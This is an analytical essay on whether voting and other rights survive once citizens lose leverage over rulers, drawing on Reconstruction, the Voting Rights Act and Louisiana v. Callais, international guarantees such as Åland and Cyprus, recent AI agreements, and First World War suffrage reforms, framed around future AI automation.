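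Jackson Giles, a Black man in Montgomery who had voted for many years, challenged Alabama's registration system, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Giles v. Harris*. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the whole system was a fraud, as Giles said, the court could hardly fix it by adding his name to the list. Holmes also wrote that an order would be useless unless officers of the court supervised Alabama's voting, and that Giles would have to seek help from the state's people or the political branches of the federal government. But the Alabamians who could still vote had just excluded him, and Congress had lost interest.

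The Fifteenth Amendment had become a parchment safeguard, a written rule that nobody has both the interest and the means to enforce. Congress has never even applied the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty for disfranchisement, which reduces a state's seats in the House in proportion to the share of men it denies the vote.

Counting from 1877, the legal right to vote outlasted the soldiers by 13 years in Mississippi, 21 in Louisiana and 25 in Virginia. Counting from the 1894 repeal of federal election enforcement laws, the gap was only four years in Louisiana, and Mississippi had adopted its new constitution four years before the repeal. Enforcement weakened in stages and the vote weakened with it, so it would be misleading to say that the vote survived for a generation with nobody to enforce it.

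The delay was still worth something. In the earlier example, where a permanent vote was worth 100, a vote that kept its full value for 21 years and then disappeared would be worth about 89. If its value declined steadily to nothing over those years, it would be worth about 62. But these calculations discount the future heavily, and in the South the grandchildren of the first Black voters bore much of the loss.

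### What soldiers and voting laws changed

In *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation*, Chacón and Jensen (2019) tested how much Black suffrage depended on the army. White landowners paid most local taxes, while poorer people gained most from the schools those taxes funded, so tax rates give some idea of which group had more political power. Chacón and Jensen compared how taxes changed in counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and checked whether the difference was greater where soldiers were present.

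During Reconstruction, counties with larger Black populations that were occupied by federal soldiers levied higher taxes than similar counties without soldiers, and their taxes fell further after the soldiers left. They also elected more Black politicians and had fewer political murders. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an elite uses money and force to offset other people's voting rights. The army probably didn't choose its posts at random, which complicates the comparison. However, Broadstreet explains that most posts closed because Congress cut the size of the occupation. Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso used this in related work on Black legislators and still found that soldiers helped Black candidates win.

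Higher taxes may also have made the backlash worse. In *Whitelashing*, the economist Trevon Logan links them to violence against Black politicians.

Historians disagree about how much the later voting laws mattered. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that they mostly confirmed what violence and fraud had already achieved. Naidu tested this by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. Such counties tend to have similar soil, crops, wages and racial attitudes, so if only one state adopts a poll tax, the amount the counties later diverge can be used to estimate the law's effect.

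| Outcome | Estimated effect of one poll tax or literacy test |
|---|---|
| Turnout for president | Down 8 to 12 per cent |
| Turnout for governor | Down 20 to 22 per cent |
| Teachers per Black child | Down 10 to 23 per cent |
| Teachers per white child | No clear change |
| Farm value per acre | Up about 3.5 per cent |
| Black population | Down about 4 per cent |

The turnout figures cover voters of all races, so the fall among Black voters was presumably steeper. Turnout in the paired counties had not been diverging before the laws, which counts against Key's argument. Even after two decades of intimidation, abolishing the legal right to vote still changed who voted and whose children had teachers.

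Naidu also estimates that disfranchisement cost Black workers at least 15 per cent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 per cent. Both figures rely on a model of wages and migration and are less secure than the results on voting. When he used all Southern counties instead of only those on state borders, the effects on turnout and schools were similar, but the rise in land values was about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

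Freedmen lost the vote even though planters needed Black workers throughout this period. The need for their labour did give Black schooling some protection. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that taking away Black residents' "meager educational opportunities" would drive the best of them out of the state and create a labour problem. Families did move in search of better schools, and local governments kept some schools open to retain workers. After full automation, a government would have no such reason to keep people from leaving.

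### Whether land would have helped

In January 1865, General William Sherman set aside coastal land in South Carolina, Georgia and Florida for freed families, in plots of up to 40 acres. About 40,000 people settled there. President Andrew Johnson returned most of the land to its former owners within about a year, and Congress never carried out a general redistribution.

One reason to think that redistributing land would have protected the Black vote is that landowners had power over the people who farmed their land. A sharecropper, who farmed someone else's land for a share of the crop, risked eviction if he voted against the landowner's wishes. Frieden and colleagues find that Reconstruction achieved less where land was well suited to cotton, and large planters usually controlled such land. In 1900, the share of Black farmers who owned their farms was 2.3 percentage points higher where about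 80 more soldiers had been within reach during Reconstruction. It was 4.8 points lower where land was more suited to cotton by a comparable amount. The researchers cannot rule out that the army went to places where freed people would have done better anyway.

The Cherokee Nation had also held slaves, but after the war a treaty with the United States gave those freed the right to claim unused land. The economist Melinda Miller found that racial inequality there in 1880 was lower than in the South. Her work is probably the closest thing to a test of what land reform would have done in the South, but it concerns wealth, so it doesn't show whether freed people with land would have kept the vote in Mississippi.

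Owners also needed courts and sheriffs to recognize their titles. Frieden and colleagues quote an army lieutenant in Florida who expected planters to try to keep land from freedmen, but to avoid open attacks "as long as there is a show of Military force". Alabama's 1901 constitution accepted ownership of 40 acres as an alternative to its literacy test, so Sherman's plots would have qualified many Black men on paper. But if many Black men had owned such plots, Alabama could have chosen a different test, and its registrars could turn away qualified applicants in any case. Land would probably have made landlords' threats less effective and slowed disfranchisement, but it is less likely to have prevented it.

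The benefits of schooling outlasted Black voting rights. Frieden and colleagues estimate that local property taxes were about a third higher in counties where Republicans won in 1870, and that higher taxes were associated with more Black children in school. Counties with more Black children in school in 1870 also had more Black men in better-paid occupations in 1940. Nobody could take an education away, but it kept its value because employers and customers would pay for educated work, which citizens could not count on if AI had replaced them in their jobs.

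### The amendment comes back into use

In 1915 the Supreme Court used the Fifteenth Amendment to strike down Oklahoma's version of the grandfather exemption. Oklahoma promptly gave most of the Black men it had excluded 12 days to register or lose the vote for life, and that law stood until 1939. In 1944 the court used the amendment again to end whites-only primaries. Each ruling removed one device, but officials usually had other ways to keep Black people from voting.

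Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965 under its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais*, 2026). The act suspended literacy tests in much of the South and sent federal examiners to register voters. Under Section 5, places with a record of discrimination had to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, so officials could no longer replace each banned restriction with a new one. Before the act, about 7 per cent of eligible Black people in Mississippi were registered. By the summer of 1966, 33 per cent were registered in Mississippi and 52 per cent across eleven Southern states, according to the Voter Education Project (1966).

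People who think rights outlast the power that won them can point to the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed as an ordinary law under the Fifteenth Amendment and the Supreme Court upheld the next year. Without that amendment, supporters would have needed another constitutional basis for the law or a new amendment ratified by three quarters of the states. Ratification might have been possible, since the states had approved a ban on poll taxes in federal elections in 1964, but Florida and Tennessee were the only former Confederate states to ratify that ban before it was adopted.

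Enforcement of the Fifteenth Amendment resumed because Black Americans had regained some political leverage, not because of the amendment alone. Millions of Black Southerners had moved to Northern cities where they could vote, and politicians there wanted their support. Protesters had made the South's treatment of Black citizens a national crisis. In March 1965 Alabama police attacked people setting out from Selma to march for the vote, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act five months later. The amendment made this leverage easier to use. If automation permanently ended citizens' leverage, a similar guarantee could go unenforced indefinitely.

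The Supreme Court has since removed much of the act's force. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it voted five to four to strike down the formula that determined which places needed approval under Section 5. The majority thought the formula was out of date because conditions had improved so much. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Congress could write a new formula but has not.

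Voters could still sue under Section 2, which bans discriminatory voting rules nationwide. The American Constitution Society's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) explains how such a suit led to the latest case. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but after the 2020 census the legislature drew only one majority-Black district out of six. Black voters sued under Section 2, and the legislature then drew a second. Other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court agreed with them 6–3 in *Louisiana v. Callais*. It held that Section 2 had not required the second district, so Louisiana had no sufficient reason to use race in drawing it.

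Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the court should never have read Section 2 as entitling racial groups to roughly proportional representation. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan called the ruling part of a "now-completed demolition" of the act, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court’s Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*. In *Bang, Bang, Bang*, the law professor Pamela Karlan (2026) warns that the ruling could dismantle a central part of the Second Reconstruction, the civil rights reforms of the 1950s and 1960s.

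The ruling soon had effects outside Louisiana. Black voters in Mississippi had won a case that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps, but *Callais* undid that victory (Bedillion 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). An election law expert quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr 2026) thinks the results of the November midterms may have softened the ruling's immediate political impact but not its long-term consequences.

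In *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction*, Russell (2026) reports that Gregory Downs, the historian who mapped the army posts used in the studies of Reconstruction, sees a possible parallel between the ruling and the end of that period. One large difference is that Black Southerners can still register and vote, which Giles could not. But with one district in six, Black voters in Louisiana could expect to choose about 17 per cent of the state's representatives, although a third of its people are Black.

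## Treaties and outside guarantors

Black Southerners could vote as long as the federal government, which their white opponents did not control, was willing to enforce that right. Citizens who expect to lose their leverage could seek a similar enforcer abroad. A guarantor is an outside party, usually another state or an international organization, that promises to enforce an agreement between a ruler and a population.

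### What a guarantor needs

A guarantor must be able to detect breaches and punish them, and must still be willing to do so decades later. That willingness is the hardest part to arrange in advance. A guarantor that imposes sanctions or takes military action loses money or lives, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners. Like the ruler, it may therefore have little reason to keep its promise when the time comes.

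In the earlier worked example, a ruler whose citizens had permanently lost their leverage gained 100 by repealing the vote. Suppose he would also lose 40 at home by repealing it. To deter him, a guarantor would have to add an expected loss of more than 60. If it threatened sanctions that would take 80 from him, but he thought there was only an even chance of their being imposed, his expected losses would total 80 and he would still repeal the vote.

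The *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) for Cyprus contains both a duty and a guarantee. In Article I, Cyprus undertakes to respect its own constitution. In Articles II and IV, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guarantee the constitution's basic articles, and each reserves the right to act alone if they cannot agree on joint action. Most human rights treaties state only a duty, as Article I does. A committee reads governments' reports, but no state has undertaken to act on them.

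### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Main terms | Possible enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority treaties, from 1919 | Language, religious and cultural rights | Council of the League of Nations | Poland stopped cooperating in 1934, and the system ended with the League |
| Åland, 1921 | Swedish-language schools, limits on land sales to outsiders | Council of the League | Autonomy still in force |
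| South Tyrol, 1946 | German-language schools, self-government | Austria | Weak autonomy at first, much stronger since 1972 |
| Cyprus, 1960 | Power-sharing constitution, no partition | Greece, Turkey, United Kingdom | Power-sharing collapsed in 1963, island divided since 1974 |
| Hong Kong, 1984 | Own courts, freedoms and economic system for 50 years from 1997 | None named, though Britain was the other party | Mostly kept until China imposed a security law in 2020 |

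When outside guarantees failed, the guarantors usually knew about the breaches. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, kept a commissioner in Danzig, a German-speaking port that the peace settlement had separated from Germany. *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2025) cites a League history according to which Danzig was on the agenda at nearly every Council session before December 1927. The Nazis still took over the city's government in 1933, and Germany annexed the city in 1939.

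The League of Nations had little means of enforcing minority protections and little interest in doing so. Jansson (2020) recounts in *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level* that sixteen states had accepted minority obligations at the system's peak, nearly all of them in Central and Eastern Europe. They resented rules that Britain and France did not have to follow. The League's Council had no troops, and its members seldom wanted to quarrel with a friendly government over its minorities. When Poland said in 1934 that it would stop cooperating until every country accepted the same duties, the League could not make it resume.

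Britain was also well informed about Hong Kong, since its government reported to parliament on the city every six months. But the Sino-British Joint Declaration names no court to hear disputes and sets no penalty for a breach. In 2017 China's foreign ministry called it a historical document with no practical significance. After China imposed the security law, Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and opened a visa route that more than 150,000 people have used, but China kept the law. China also needed the city less by then. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent the size of mainland China's in 1997 and a little over 2 per cent in 2020, though the city still mattered as a financial centre.

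In Cyprus, the guarantors had armies and strong interests, but they wanted different things. The constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, about 18 per cent of the population, a vice-president with a veto and 30 per cent of the seats in parliament. This arrangement broke down in fighting in December 1963, and no guarantor restored it. In July 1974 the military government of Greece, itself a guarantor, backed a coup by supporters of union with Greece. Britain declined to intervene jointly, so Turkey invaded, citing its right to act alone under Article IV, which permits action only to restore the constitutional order. Turkish troops then occupied more than a third of the island, creating the partition that the treaty forbids.

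South Tyrol turned out better, but it took decades. Italy had acquired this mostly German-speaking province from Austria after the First World War, and in 1946 it promised Austria that the province would govern itself. Two years later, Italy gave most of the promised powers to a larger region with an Italian-speaking majority. Austria was too weak to force Italy to comply. It took the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, and the General Assembly urged the two countries to negotiate. Meanwhile, separatists were blowing up electricity pylons. Italy and Austria settled on 137 measures in 1969, a new autonomy statute followed in 1972, and Austria declared the dispute closed in 1992. German speakers also had a party in the Italian parliament whose votes governments sometimes needed, so Austria probably deserves only part of the credit.

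Åland is the most puzzling success. In 1920, most of the roughly 20,000 people on these Swedish-speaking islands wanted to join Sweden. The League of Nations left the islands under Finland but promised to watch over their schools, land and local voting rights. The islanders never appealed to the League. Jansson suggests that they expected to lose, and any complaint had to go through the Finnish government. Sweden gave them little support. The League dissolved in 1946 and the United Nations did not take over its role, so Spiliopoulou Åkermark calls the guarantee "frozen". The autonomy survived anyway, partly because Finland cannot amend it without the consent of the islands' parliament. Jansson attributes its survival to politics in the surrounding states, not to the League's design.

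Finland and Italy were democracies for most of this time, and each wanted good relations with the neighbour concerned, which had given up its claim to the territory. They also had to concede little to keep the promise, because it covered a small part of the population. The ruler of an automated state would have to concede far more to honour a guarantee for all citizens, and so would have more reason to break it.

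### What larger studies found

Barbara Walter's research on civil wars offers the strongest case for guarantors. A negotiated peace usually requires at least one side to disarm, after which it can no longer punish the other for cheating. Citizens who lose their leverage over rulers would be in much the same position. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, also by Walter, counts 41 civil wars, of which 17 had formal negotiations and 8 had a settlement that both sides carried out. Talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise.

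Seventeen is a small number, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that look likely to hold. Dwyer (2017) pointed out in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about. Guarantors can also leave when staying becomes more dangerous. In Rwanda in April 1994, soldiers murdered ten Belgian members of the UN force overseeing a peace agreement. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the force to a few hundred while the genocide was under way.

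Citizens would also need guarantors to stay longer than Walter's do. Walter's *Committing to Peace* stresses the danger of the disarmament period, and adds that each side needs a guaranteed share of power in the first post-war government. Former rebels can then rely on ministries, votes and some of their old organization. Citizens of a fully automated state might have nothing comparable once the guarantor left.

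Jon Pevehouse studied a longer-lasting kind of outside support in *Democracy from Above* (2005). Using data from 1950 to 1992, he found that new democracies tended to last longer if they joined regional organizations made up mostly of democracies. This may simply be because such organizations admit countries that were going to stay democratic anyway, but their members have sometimes visibly helped a democracy survive. When General Lino Oviedo threatened a coup in Paraguay in 1996, Brazil and Argentina warned that the country would lose its place in their trade bloc, Mercosur, if he went ahead, and he backed down.

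Treaties can have some effect even when no other state enforces them. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons compared countries that had ratified treaties on matters such as torture and women's rights with countries that had not, and tried to account for governments choosing which treaties to join. Ratification helped most in countries between dictatorship and stable democracy, where people had reason to complain and some chance of success. Local campaigners and lawyers used the treaties to make demands and win cases, while foreign governments rarely enforced them, so the benefits depended on citizens' ability to pressure the state.

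The European Union has tried withholding money. In December 2022 its governments suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary over corruption and weak public procurement rules, and the EU held back much more on other grounds. Hungary passed some judicial reforms, and a year later the European Commission released about €10 billion, one day before a summit at which Viktor Orbán could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. Kim Lane Scheppele and John Morijn call the EU's record of freezing funds "uneven" in *Money for Nothing?*. In *The European Union's Authoritarian Equilibrium* (2020), R. Daniel Kelemen argued that EU money and the freedom of the unhappiest citizens to move abroad had been helping governments like Hungary's stay in power.

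Orbán's party and its Polish counterpart kept their hold on the state, despite the EU's freeze on their countries' funds, until voters removed them. In Hungary, Péter Magyar campaigned partly on a promise to bring the frozen funds home. So the EU's pressure worked partly by giving voters another reason to change their government. A ruler who lived on AI revenue would need foreign money less and could worry less about elections, so a guarantor would have to withhold something he still needed, such as chips, minerals or energy.

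### The AI convention and the Paris Call

Two recent international agreements on AI set out duties but have no guarantor. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, drew up a convention on AI, human rights and democracy. States that join must keep AI consistent with their human rights obligations and adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses it to undermine elections, parliaments or independent courts.

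Each state appoints its own overseer and reports to a conference of the member states within two years. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and the convention creates no new court where individuals can complain. It excludes national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still binds them there. These exceptions cover much of the automation that could free a ruler from depending on soldiers and police.

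The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified the convention. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe.

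People in the Council of Europe's 46 member states can already sue their governments in the European Court of Human Rights, and they could do so over many abuses of AI. The court's judgments are binding, but the other governments supervise compliance, and the strongest penalty they can impose is expulsion. They expelled Russia in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine, and Russians then lost the right to bring cases over anything that happened after September of that year.

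The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a declaration with no ratification procedure or penalties. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. They promise to develop common ways of evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings of serious incidents. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and companies promise to be able to shut down their own models.

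*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Even full compliance would do little for citizens' leverage, because the declaration is about dangerous models. It does not limit how many police officers a government may replace with machines or guarantee anyone an income.

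### If the guarantors are automating too

Governments often defend people abroad because their own voters care about them. Austrian politicians took up South Tyrol's cause partly for this reason. If AI made Austria's government less dependent on Austrians, it could ignore their wishes, including those about South Tyrol. A guarantee might then fail at the same time as the domestic protections it was supposed to back up.

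Adding more guarantors would help less than it seems, because automation could make them all lose interest together. If five states each had an even chance of losing interest for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five did so would be about 3 per cent. If automation were the shared cause, that chance could be as high as 50 per cent. States will automate at different speeds, so one that still depended on its own people might go on defending citizens elsewhere for a while. But it would probably be poorer and militarily weaker than the ruler it had to restrain.

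Refuge abroad also depends on the host country's need for workers. Britain expected the people arriving from Hong Kong to pay more in tax than they cost. A country that no longer needed workers would have less reason to take in another country's citizens.

Governments can also enforce agreements out of self-interest, whatever their own citizens think. The Soviet Union was not among the ten states that signed the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1921). Yet according to Jansson, when Finland and Sweden agreed to refortify the islands in 1938–39, the Soviet Union stopped them through the League Council. Stalin's government answered to hardly anyone at home, and it acted because fortified islands in the Baltic could have threatened Soviet security.

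A rival might likewise insist on limits to another country's robot army, since the rival could be its next target. Citizens would benefit if those limits left the ruler dependent on human soldiers. But rivals would have little to gain from enforcing a citizen's right to vote or receive an income, much as the Soviet Union cared about guns on Åland but had no comparable reason to care about its schools. Rivals might also trade those rights away for something they wanted more.

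Foreign powers can also side with the ruler out of self-interest. In January 2022 a Russian-led alliance sent some 2,500 troops to Kazakhstan to support its president during mass protests. Automated governments that feared unrest might promise to protect one another against their own populations.

It would help if the guarantor could enforce the agreement with very little effort or risk. For example, a ruler could deposit assets abroad and agree that they would go to his citizens if he broke his word. Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which was much easier than fighting. The holder would still have to get the money to people inside a hostile state, and might be tempted to keep it. The ruler would also have to agree to the deposit, which he would be unlikely to do once he no longer needed his citizens.

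## Votes granted for mass war and kept after demobilization

Citizens can seldom count on help from abroad, so it matters whether a right can last at home after the need that led rulers to grant it has passed. The First World War seems to offer a test. Governments needed millions of men to fight and millions of women to fill the jobs those men left, and many countries widened the vote during the war or soon after. Once the armies demobilized, the new voters in most of the older democracies kept the vote.

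### Why governments paid soldiers with votes

Before railways, an army of a million men would have starved, because armies fed themselves mostly from the land they marched through. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compares army sizes for 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, using 443 cases of a country at war in a given year. After 1859, when France first moved troops by train on a large scale, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average. France had 800,000 men under arms at Napoleon's peak and more than five million in 1918, though people often credit the French Revolution with creating mass armies.

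Wartime armies shrank again after 1970, by about 1.2 million men. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to missiles and other precise long-range weapons. Their evidence here is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when they leave out the two world wars.

A government can conscript men but can't easily make them fight hard. In the model in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008), the elite therefore offers soldiers either money or the vote, and soldiers make an effort only if they expect enough in return. If the elite breaks its promise, soldiers won't fight in the next war and the country will lose it. Another war is likely just after the last one, but if it doesn't come, peace becomes more secure and the elite has less to fear from breaking its promise.

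Suppose, using made-up numbers, that soldiers will fight only if citizens get 10 a year for good, which costs the elite 100 in present value, and that a lost war would cost the elite 400. Just after a war, there is an even chance of another within a year. Once peace is secure, the chance is 1 per cent a year. With the same discounting as in the earlier examples, breaking the promise just after a war costs the elite about 195 in expected losses, more than the 100 it would save, so it keeps paying. In secure peace, breaking the promise costs only about 33, so the elite would stop. Soldiers can foresee this, so they don't trust a promise of money, but they can trust a promise of the vote because the elite has to grant it while another war still looks likely.

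The result depends on how much the elite would lose in a defeat. In this example, the elite offers nothing if that loss is below about 205. If the loss is above about 1,210, it would keep paying even in secure peace, so it has no need to give up power. Ticchi and Vindigni think Germany, surrounded by rivals and with no natural borders, was in this position, and that this is why it built a welfare state without becoming a democracy. Britain and the United States were safer behind their seas and gave their people the vote.

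Like Acemoglu and Robinson's first model, this one assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, so it can't explain why the vote would last. In the example, repealing the vote would save the elite 67 once peace was secure.

### Evidence that war widened the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link across countries from the early nineteenth century on. In 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, they found 47 occasions when a government extended it to poorer men.

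| Situation | Estimated yearly chance that more men got the vote |
|---|---|
| No conscription, at peace or at war | About 1.5 per cent |
| Conscription, at peace | 2.3 per cent |
| Conscription, at war | 11.9 per cent |

The last figure must be based on fairly few wars, but it held up when the researchers changed the timing and controlled for fixed differences between countries. Conscription did not make other democratic reforms more likely, even just after a war, when armed men were coming home and a revolt was easiest. Ingesson and colleagues conclude that governments were compensating soldiers more than trying to prevent a revolution.

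The same study found no clear effect of conscription on women's suffrage, as one would expect if the vote was given in return for military service. But war may have helped women in other ways. Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that twentieth-century countries that fought foreign wars were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards, and linked this to national unity and ideological fervour. Arnsbarger (2023), in *The Political Economy of Women’s Suffrage and World War I*, links support for women's suffrage in the United States to the growth of women's employment between 1910 and 1920. The American Civil War seems to have had the opposite effect. Calder (2024) found that people in towns with more casualties were less likely to petition for women's suffrage afterwards.

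### Britain in 1918

Britain's reform began with a rule that men had to live in a constituency to vote there, which meant that soldiers who had spent a year abroad lost their votes. In 1916 the Unionist politician Edward Carson asked whether MPs could extend the vote to "soldiers and sailors as such", according to *Special Register Bill* in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. The Representation of the People Act, which became law in February 1918, before the war ended, went much further. It gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from the age of 19. Women got it at 30 if they or their husbands met a modest property test.

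The electorate grew from 7.7 million to 21.4 million. Hornsey Historical Society's *Women and the Vote in 1919* puts the new voters at 5.2 million men and 8.5 million women. Parliament also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years, although Hansard records complaints that a franchise bill was the wrong place to punish them. The ban is fairly direct evidence that MPs thought men earned the vote by serving.

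The case of women is less clear. In the *Debate on the Representation of the People Bill* in May 1917, the Home Secretary, George Cave, asked whether Parliament could refuse women a voice after calling on them for so much. But many of the women in munitions factories were in their twenties, too young to get the vote. According to UK Parliament's *The Representation of the People Act 1918*, the Speaker of the Commons, who had chaired the talks on reform, later explained that the minimum age of 30 was meant to keep the number of women voters close to the number of men. Suffrage societies accepted these terms as a reasonable compromise, according to the Library of Congress (2020), and Walter Long, a minister who strongly opposed women's suffrage, thought they were limited enough for opponents like him to accept.

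Historians once treated Britain as the best example of women gaining the vote because of war. Feminist historians objected that this view ignored decades of campaigning before the war, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The two explanations are compatible, because the campaign had made women's suffrage a serious proposal and the war gave opponents a respectable reason to accept it.

### People who fought without getting the vote, and neutrals who got it anyway

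More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, and in 1919 Britain gave India provincial councils that only a small minority of Indians could elect. France recruited well over 100,000 West Africans. People from four coastal towns in Senegal already had a deputy in the French parliament, and France confirmed their citizenship in return for military service. Other West Africans who fought remained subjects. More than 350,000 Black Americans served, but Southern states continued to exclude Black voters. In Canada, a 1917 law gave the vote to Indigenous people serving in the forces, but most others with Indian status could not vote in federal elections until 1960.

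These governments needed the soldiers, so being needed was evidently not enough to secure rights. The Senegalese townspeople had a deputy to bargain for them, while most colonial soldiers had no one in parliament and little power to punish a government at the next election. French women had no votes to bargain with either. France put about a fifth of its population into uniform and depended heavily on women's work, but women there did not get the vote until 1944.

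Neutral countries also extended the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni's list of countries where universal suffrage followed major wars includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, all of which stayed out of the First World War. The list dates Norway's reform to 1915, although the paper also quotes a scholar who says Norway already had universal and equal suffrage before the war. The neutrals did keep conscript armies, but Ingesson and colleagues found little effect from conscription in peacetime. Fear of revolution seems a better explanation for Sweden, where parliament agreed to universal suffrage in December 1918, a month after revolution toppled the German Kaiser. This fits the earlier finding by Aidt and Jensen that revolutions abroad led to reforms at home. Another explanation, from Tripp's *War, Revolution, and the Expansion of Women's Political Representation*, is that women often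 gained the vote when empires collapsed and new states wrote their rules from scratch.

### Why the vote survived demobilization

At least four things could explain why Britain's new voters kept the vote after 1918. The government may have expected to need soldiers again, as in Ticchi and Vindigni's model. Industry still needed workers. The parties wanted the new voters' support, and any attempt at repeal would have met resistance.

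The first explanation does not fit Britain well. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years, and conscription ended the next year. In 1928 the government made the assumption roll forward automatically, and Parliament gave women the vote on the same terms as men. By Ticchi and Vindigni's logic, a government expecting a long peace should have looked for ways to reduce what it gave its citizens.

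Competition between parties probably mattered more. The 13.7 million new voters made up nearly two thirds of the electorate, so a party that proposed to disfranchise them would first have had to win an election in which they could vote. When MPs looked for savings in 1922, they debated whether to drop one of the two yearly registers of voters, which would save about £150,000 (Hansard (1922)), and nobody needed to defend the right to vote itself. People had also begun to use that right. Boelmann and Stapper (2026) found that German women were more likely to vote and to run for parliament in counties where a suffrage club had existed and more men had been away at war.

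But workers also had plenty of leverage. Britain lost more than 80 million working days to strikes in 1921, mostly in coal mining, and coal powered nearly everything. A government that tried to restore the old electorate would have faced miners, railway workers and several million trained ex-soldiers. Both the parties' interests and the workers' leverage favoured keeping the vote, so we cannot tell from the British case whether either alone would have been enough. This makes 1919 a weak test of whether rights outlast leverage, because only one kind of leverage had declined.

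### Countries that took the vote back

Other countries reversed the gains of 1918 within 15 years. In 1922 Hungary's government cut the electorate from about 40 per cent of the population to about 28 per cent, and brought back open voting in most of the countryside, so landlords and officials there could see how people voted. Italy gave some women the vote in local elections in 1925, then abolished those elections a few months later. In 1928 it replaced competitive parliamentary elections with a vote for or against a single list. Germany held its last multi-party election of the period in March 1933.

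Between the wars, the need for conscripts did not reliably protect the vote. Italy, Poland, Spain and the Baltic states had conscription and still became dictatorships or something close to it. So did Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, where the peace treaties banned conscription, but Britain and the United States had none for most of the period and remained democracies. Germany's rulers brought conscription back in 1935, two years after they had abolished free elections, and raised one of the largest armies in history. They used propaganda, social benefits and severe punishments to make men fight, and did not need to offer them a vote.

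Over a longer period, Ingesson and colleagues also found no link between conscription and either the survival of democracy or coups. Argentina had conscription throughout its repeated coups, and conscripts took part in Chile's 1973 coup. Conscripts in a reasonably disciplined army find it hard to organize to refuse orders. Although their service may have helped to win the vote, it did little to protect it afterward.

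Strikes may have mattered more. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike helped defeat them within days. Union leaders did not call one in early 1933, when about six million Germans were registered as unemployed and employers could have replaced strikers easily. They had other reasons not to strike, including the split between Social Democrats and Communists and Hitler's legal appointment. Still, German workers had much less power to defend the vote in 1933, when they lost it, than in 1920.

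### After conscription ended

The end of conscription in secure democracies is a better test than demobilization in 1919, because governments stopped needing mass armies for good, or thought they had. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Konstantinidis notes that France, Italy and Spain kept larger conscript forces until after the Cold War. None of these countries took the vote away from the people it no longer called up.

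Young adults are the clearest case. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, largely because people thought men old enough to be sent to Vietnam were old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, and 18-year-olds have kept the vote for more than fifty years. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after the last call-up. Sweden stopped conscripting in 2010 and started again in 2018, and neither change affected who could vote.

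So the vote can survive the loss of one important kind of leverage for at least half a century. But citizens kept other kinds. Rich democracies still needed nearly all of them as workers and taxpayers, and still needed volunteers for the army, though autonomous weapons might later remove the need for volunteers.

High wartime taxes on the rich did not last as well as the vote. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments imposed these taxes during the world wars because poorer people were risking their lives. People argued that if the state conscripted men, it should conscript wealth too. Countries that mobilized for the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more than countries that did not mobilize.

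| Top rate | High point | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US income tax | 94 per cent in 1944 | 28 per cent in 1988, 37 per cent now |
| US estate tax | 77 per cent from 1941 to 1976 | 40 per cent now |
| British tax on estates | 80 per cent in 1949 | 40 per cent since 1988 |

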